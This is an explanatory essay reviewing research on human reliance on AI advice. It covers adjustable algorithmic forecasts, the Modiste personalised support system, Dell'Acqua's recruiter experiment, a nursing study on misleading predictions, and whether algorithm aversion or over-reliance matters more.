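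Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a much smaller gain in uptake. Their 292 participants did the same maths task but chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it freely.

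The adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. People were less likely to change the advice when it was badly wrong than when it was nearly right, and they made smaller changes to the worst advice. They received no feedback and had no information about the students that the algorithm lacked, so they had little way to recognise a large error. The design also makes a negative result more likely, since switching from a person to an equally accurate algorithm cannot improve the predictions. The finding about large errors is more troubling, because catching them is one of the main reasons for having a human supervisor.

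People adjust forecasts better when they have information the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain experts by Fildes and others, in which large adjustments to algorithmic forecasts reduced error but small ones did not help. A tight limit on adjustments, such as two percentiles, stops bad judges from doing much damage, but it also stops a well-informed person from correcting a forecast that is off by 30 percentiles.

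If letting people adjust forecasts by two percentiles works as well as letting them adjust by ten, perhaps a feeling of control would be enough. A reader raises this question in *Zerilli2022TransparencyModulates*, published notes on the review. The experiments cannot answer it because participants had real control. Dietvorst and colleagues told them how far they could adjust the forecasts, made them type out a sentence about the rule, and paid them according to the adjusted figures. Nobody tested what happens when a system ignores its users' changes, or how people react when they find out.

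Offering users a small adjustment is honest if they know how small it is, but dishonest if an organisation presents it as oversight. Sele and Chugunova list accountability, legal safeguards and quality control among the reasons for keeping a human in the loop. An official who can move a risk score by only two points can provide none of these when the score is wrong by 30, yet may still be blamed for the decision. A control that exists only to reassure people would also increase their trust without giving them better grounds for it.

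### Dividing the work case by case

Sele and Chugunova's participants had to decide for themselves when to step in, and they often chose badly. Dynamic task allocation, which Zerilli and colleagues also suggest, removes that decision by settling who handles a case before anyone starts on it. A simple version would work like this:

1. When a case arrives, the software estimates how likely the person and the machine each are to get it right, based on their results in similar cases.
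2. It gives the case to whichever has the better chance.
3. Once the correct answer is available, it records whether the decision was right.
4. It updates its estimates before the next case.

Ben, in the earlier example, got 85 of 100 cases right by following the AI where it was 90% certain and using his own judgement elsewhere. An allocator could send the first 50 cases to the AI and the other 50 to Ben. The total would still be 85, with Ben handling half as many cases and never having to watch a machine that is usually right. But nobody would check the AI's 50 cases, five of which are wrong. The software would also stop learning how well Ben handles that kind of case, unless it occasionally gave him one.

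*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), by Bhatt, Chen, Weller and colleagues, addresses a related problem. In its system, Modiste, the person makes every decision and the software chooses what help to show. Modiste starts with no information about the person. For each case, it estimates how likely the person is to make a mistake with each form of support and picks the form with the lowest estimate, while leaving room to try less-tested options. Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem, after a gambler who has to learn which slot machines pay best by playing them.

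One version of Modiste makes its estimates from similar past cases. Suppose someone made one mistake on four similar maths questions answered alone, and two mistakes on four answered with a language model's help. The estimated error is 25% without the model and 50% with it, so Modiste will probably hide the model for the next such question.

Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on 80 online workers. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 images, either alone, with a model's prediction or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had corrupted some images so that each form of support worked for some animals but not others. By the last ten images, people using the version based on similar cases made significantly fewer mistakes than those who always saw the same form of support. They also did better than people whose support followed a policy learned from other participants.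 The result is promising, but each group had only five people and the task was designed to reward switching between forms of support.

The other 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. They could have help from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model that did well on every subject except mathematics. Modiste often learned to hide the model's answers to mathematics questions from people who were good at mathematics. Its users did better than people working without the model, but on average no better than people who always saw the model's answers, because most participants did better with the model. With a stronger model, hiding the answers would probably help laypeople on even fewer questions.

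Personalised support is therefore useful when people have different strengths and no single form of help is best throughout. It reduces over-reliance by hiding unhelpful advice, so users don't have to recognise it. This makes it an odd form of transparency, because the software, not the user, decides when to rely on the AI. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that people can still blindly follow bad advice when Modiste shows it.

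Modiste also needs the right answer immediately after each decision. A hospital may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, and a parole board never learns whether someone it kept in prison would have reoffended.

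## Evidence from professional work, and whether distrust or over-reliance matters more

Slow feedback is only one way professional work differs from an experiment. Zerilli and colleagues wrote their review partly to draw attention to ecological validity. Most of the experiments described so far gave lay people or students short, unfamiliar tasks. Because the researchers assign people to groups at random and know the right answers, they can tell whether a display changes behaviour and whether the change helps. But they can't tell how large the effect would be for a doctor or a recruiter, who has years of training, information the software lacks and a reputation to lose.

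Mistakes also appear at a different rate. Someone who judges 40 cases with a system that is right 75% of the time will see about ten mistakes in one sitting. A doctor who reads 40 scans a week with a system that is right 99% of the time will see one roughly every two and a half weeks, which leaves much more time for complacency to set in.

Explanations may also work differently for experts. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xuhai Xu and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 on the "divergent impacts" of explainable AI on clinicians and lay people diagnosing skin conditions.

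It is hard to say whether laboratory results understate or overstate complacency. Scientists who studied people working alongside a robot acknowledge in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that loafing is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory, because participants know that researchers are watching them. But a long run of quick decisions may encourage more complacency than ordinary work does.

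### Experiments and clinical practice

Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, came to this second concern through an experiment. They asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from photographs with DoctOral-AI, a prototype that distinguishes cancer from ulcers and injuries. One version of the screen showed all the information at once, and the other revealed it in stages to make people think before they accepted the AI's answer. The staged version seemed to have the opposite effect. One participant said it "seems to have a machine that thinks", and the average weight of advice rose from 0.10 to 0.14, particularly among the less experienced.

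Ten people are too few to establish that effect, and Turchi and colleagues give more weight to the interviews. A senior clinician told them, "We don’t actually work this way," and explained that a diagnosis also depends on whether the patient smokes, wears braces or is old. Participants said they would consult an AI mainly on complex or ambiguous cases, rather than on one case after another.

Clinicians' selective use of AI affects how the laboratory figures should be interpreted. An AI that is right in 90% of all cases may be right in only 70% of the difficult ones, and the clinician will do worse on those too. An experiment that uses a random mix of cases therefore doesn't measure how accurate the AI or the clinician is on the cases where the clinician would seek advice. Turchi and colleagues also want evaluations to cover more than accuracy, because clinicians consider how much harm a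 wrong diagnosis would do.

Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, doubts whether many results would hold even in a second laboratory. Collins works on financial decisions and has read hundreds of papers on human-AI interaction. He complains of weak theories, small samples and very little preregistration, the practice of recording hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Researchers who skip it can try several analyses and report whichever one worked. Fewer than 10% of the papers he read had openly available data. When he asked researchers for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, but most never replied.

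Psychology had similar problems, and one large project could reproduce only 36% of the papers it tested. Collins does not expect this field's findings to be tested in the same way, because rebuilding another team's model and interface costs too much. He advises readers to change their minds only slightly until independent, preregistered studies agree.

His figures come from his own reading, not a systematic survey. Still, his advice suits the smallest experiments well, such as the comparison of bar charts with confidence scores and the image test of Modiste.

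### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a preregistered experiment, Dell'Acqua tested professionals on a task closer to their normal work. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, and asked each to decide which of 44 applicants for a software engineering job deserved an interview. The recruiters had to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so he knew the right answers.

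One group of recruiters worked without AI. Each of the other groups had an AI and knew its accuracy, which was about 75%, about 85% or 100%. Recruiters learned whether they were right on the first 12 résumés, and the main analysis covers the other 32. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of a résumé, so Dell’Acqua could measure their effort.

All three AI systems improved accuracy on average. But recruiters with the 75% AI were more accurate than those with the 85% AI, and they spent more time and clicked more than any other group. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the 75% AI also made more correct decisions, but not significantly more, so part of the gap may come from recruiters with the 85% AI being too confident in their mistakes. The result compares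 recruiters assisted by each AI, so it does not show that those with the 75% AI were more accurate than the 85% AI working alone.

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. The recruiter sees the machine's signal and works out how likely the applicant is to be good. They can then go with the more likely answer or study the résumé, which always reveals the truth but takes effort. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of studying subtracts C, studying yields 1 − C. The recruiter therefore studies a résumé only when the chance that the applicant is good lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise machine pushes more applicants outside that range, so the recruiter studies fewer résumés and passes on more of the machine's mistakes.

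Suppose half the applicants are good and C is 0.1. For 1,000 résumés, the model gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Résumés studied | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 75% | 800 | 10 |
| 88% | 406 | 16 |
| 97% | 96 | 7 |

As the machine improves, mistakes first increase, because the recruiter's attention falls faster than the machine improves, and then decrease, because the machine makes fewer mistakes for the recruiter to accept. The recruiter is still acting rationally. Moving from the 75% machine to the 88% one adds six wrong decisions but saves the effort of studying 394 résumés, which the recruiter values as much as about 39 right decisions. An employer who bears the consequences of bad hires may not think the saved effort justifies the extra mistakes.

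The model generously assumes that recruiters always find the right answer when they study a case. Dell'Acqua says that if recruiters can make mistakes, a near-perfect machine would give better results than a useless one, but results could still dip with machines of intermediate quality.

Experienced recruiters accounted for much of the benefit of the weaker AI. They did better with it than less experienced recruiters, but worse with the 85% AI and the perfect one. They were generally more willing to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was often wrong but meant they under-relied on it when it was always right.

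### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dell'Acqua suggests that better pay or more interesting work might keep recruiters attentive. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) found a problem that extra effort may not solve. They studied 12 licensed nurses and 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. The study is therefore better evidence about people entering the profession than about experienced staff.

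Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant vital signs, or with both. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The researchers describe these results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

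The loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases. If a nurse without AI has an average concern of 8 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 100% loss would remove the four-point difference, and a 120% loss would leave the nurse slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

The AI struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily alone, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those cases. This happened even though the partnership was ideal in theory, like Ben's in the earlier example. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, and notes alone had a similar but weaker effect, so this form of explanation did not protect them from bad advice.

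Morey and colleagues think the predictions changed how participants thought about the patient, not that participants were lazy or had consciously handed the decision to the AI. This is closer to automation bias, while the recruiters' behaviour was closer to complacency. A bonus might persuade a complacent recruiter to open the résumé, but a nurse who has already studied the chart needs some way to notice that the prediction is wrong.

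Such a tool could still improve performance on average. Taking the middle of each range, a tool that gave excellent predictions nine times in ten and badly misleading ones the tenth time would improve average performance by about 43%. Morey and colleagues object to judging safety by averages because frequent small gains can hide a rare disaster. They recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, poorly and somewhere in between.

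### Whether aversion will matter more

Both studies found professionals or trainees relying too much on imperfect systems. Yet Zerilli and colleagues expect that countering aversion to algorithms will matter more in the longer term than countering excessive regard for them. The case for this is clearest if AI keeps improving. Suppose a person and a much better AI judge 100 cases. Both are right in 68, only the AI in 27, only the person in 2, and neither in 3, so the AI alone would get 95 right and the person 70. Ignoring the AI would mean missing the 27 answers that only it got right, while always following it would mean missing only the person's 2. In the earlier example, where the AI was right in 80 cases, the corresponding figures were 20 and 10.

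Some professionals do underuse good advice. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone would have done, which suggests they gave its estimate too little weight. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI by itself. Even Dell'Acqua's recruiters sometimes overruled the perfect AI.

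Explaining how a system works may not reduce distrust of it. At the fashion company Tapestry, employees who decide how much stock to send to each shop received recommendations from one of two algorithms. They showed less aversion to the one they could not interpret, according to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* One possible reason is that people who can follow an algorithm's reasoning find more in it to dispute.

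But 27 right answers is the most a person could lose through under-reliance, and 2 is the most they could lose through over-reliance. People rarely ignore or follow a system every time. Someone who accepts the AI's good advice in 26 of the 27 cases and its bad advice in the other two loses one right answer to under-reliance and two to over-reliance. A campaign against aversion could gain that person at most one right answer.

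Whether aversion or over-reliance matters more therefore depends on how people already behave, which may change as systems improve. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the AI more often the more accurate it was. If other professionals do the same, better systems will reduce aversion without any separate strategy, and more of the remaining mistakes will come from over-reliance. But the recruiters had read the AI's accuracy in their instructions and could test it in practice rounds. People who never learn how good a system is may stay averse to it for longer.

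Comparing 27 cases with 2 also gives every mistake equal weight. If the two cases that only the person gets right are cancers the system would miss, and the 27 that only the system gets right are unnecessary follow-up scans the person would order, the two could easily matter more. They would outweigh the 27 if each missed cancer did more than 13.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. Distrust can also cause the more serious mistakes, since a doctor who ignores a good system may miss cancers that it found.

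Another weakness in the argument is that it assumes the person's own ability stays the same. Dell'Acqua cites research suggesting that people who delegate too much can lose their skills. If, after years of following the AI, the person could get only 50 cases right alone, nobody would notice while the AI worked, because the person's answers would be the AI's. The loss would appear when the system failed or met an unfamiliar kind of case.

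Someone who always follows the AI also stops being an independent check on it. In the example, a person who answers before seeing the AI's recommendation disagrees with it in at least 29 cases, counting those where exactly one of them is right. Reviewing these disagreements is an inefficient way to find individual mistakes, because the AI is right in 27 of the 29. Counting them is more useful for detecting when the AI has got worse. If a faulty update made the AI wrong in 20 of the cases that both used to get right, those disagreements would rise from 29 to 49. If everyone copied the AI's answer, there would be no disagreements before or after the update. An organisation could keep this warning sign without ignoring good advice by asking staff to judge a sample of cases before they see what the AI recommends.

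Distrust can even improve decisions in Dell'Acqua's model, because a recruiter who underestimates the AI studies more résumés. This again depends on the assumption that study always reveals the truth, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges excludes cases where the AI is more accurate than the person. In those cases, distrust is harmful if it just leads people to prefer their own guess. When the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and the person in 70, someone who re-examines a case and overrules the AI will usually be wrong.

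A year after the review, Bhatt and Weller turned to over-reliance in experiments with Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues. The team thought explanations might increase loafing by making the AI seem competent. Across eight versions of the criminal-justice task, the different forms of transparency usually had no effect on accuracy, and the groups differed only when the AI was wrong. They also studied the effect of having an outside person validate decisions, and they recommend motivating people by making their work more visible to others.

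This was not a retraction of the review's claim, which was about the longer term. The later experiments did not compare the harm from loafing with the harm from aversion, but they do complicate the forecast, because users of a better AI will see the same long runs of correct decisions that the researchers used to induce loafing.
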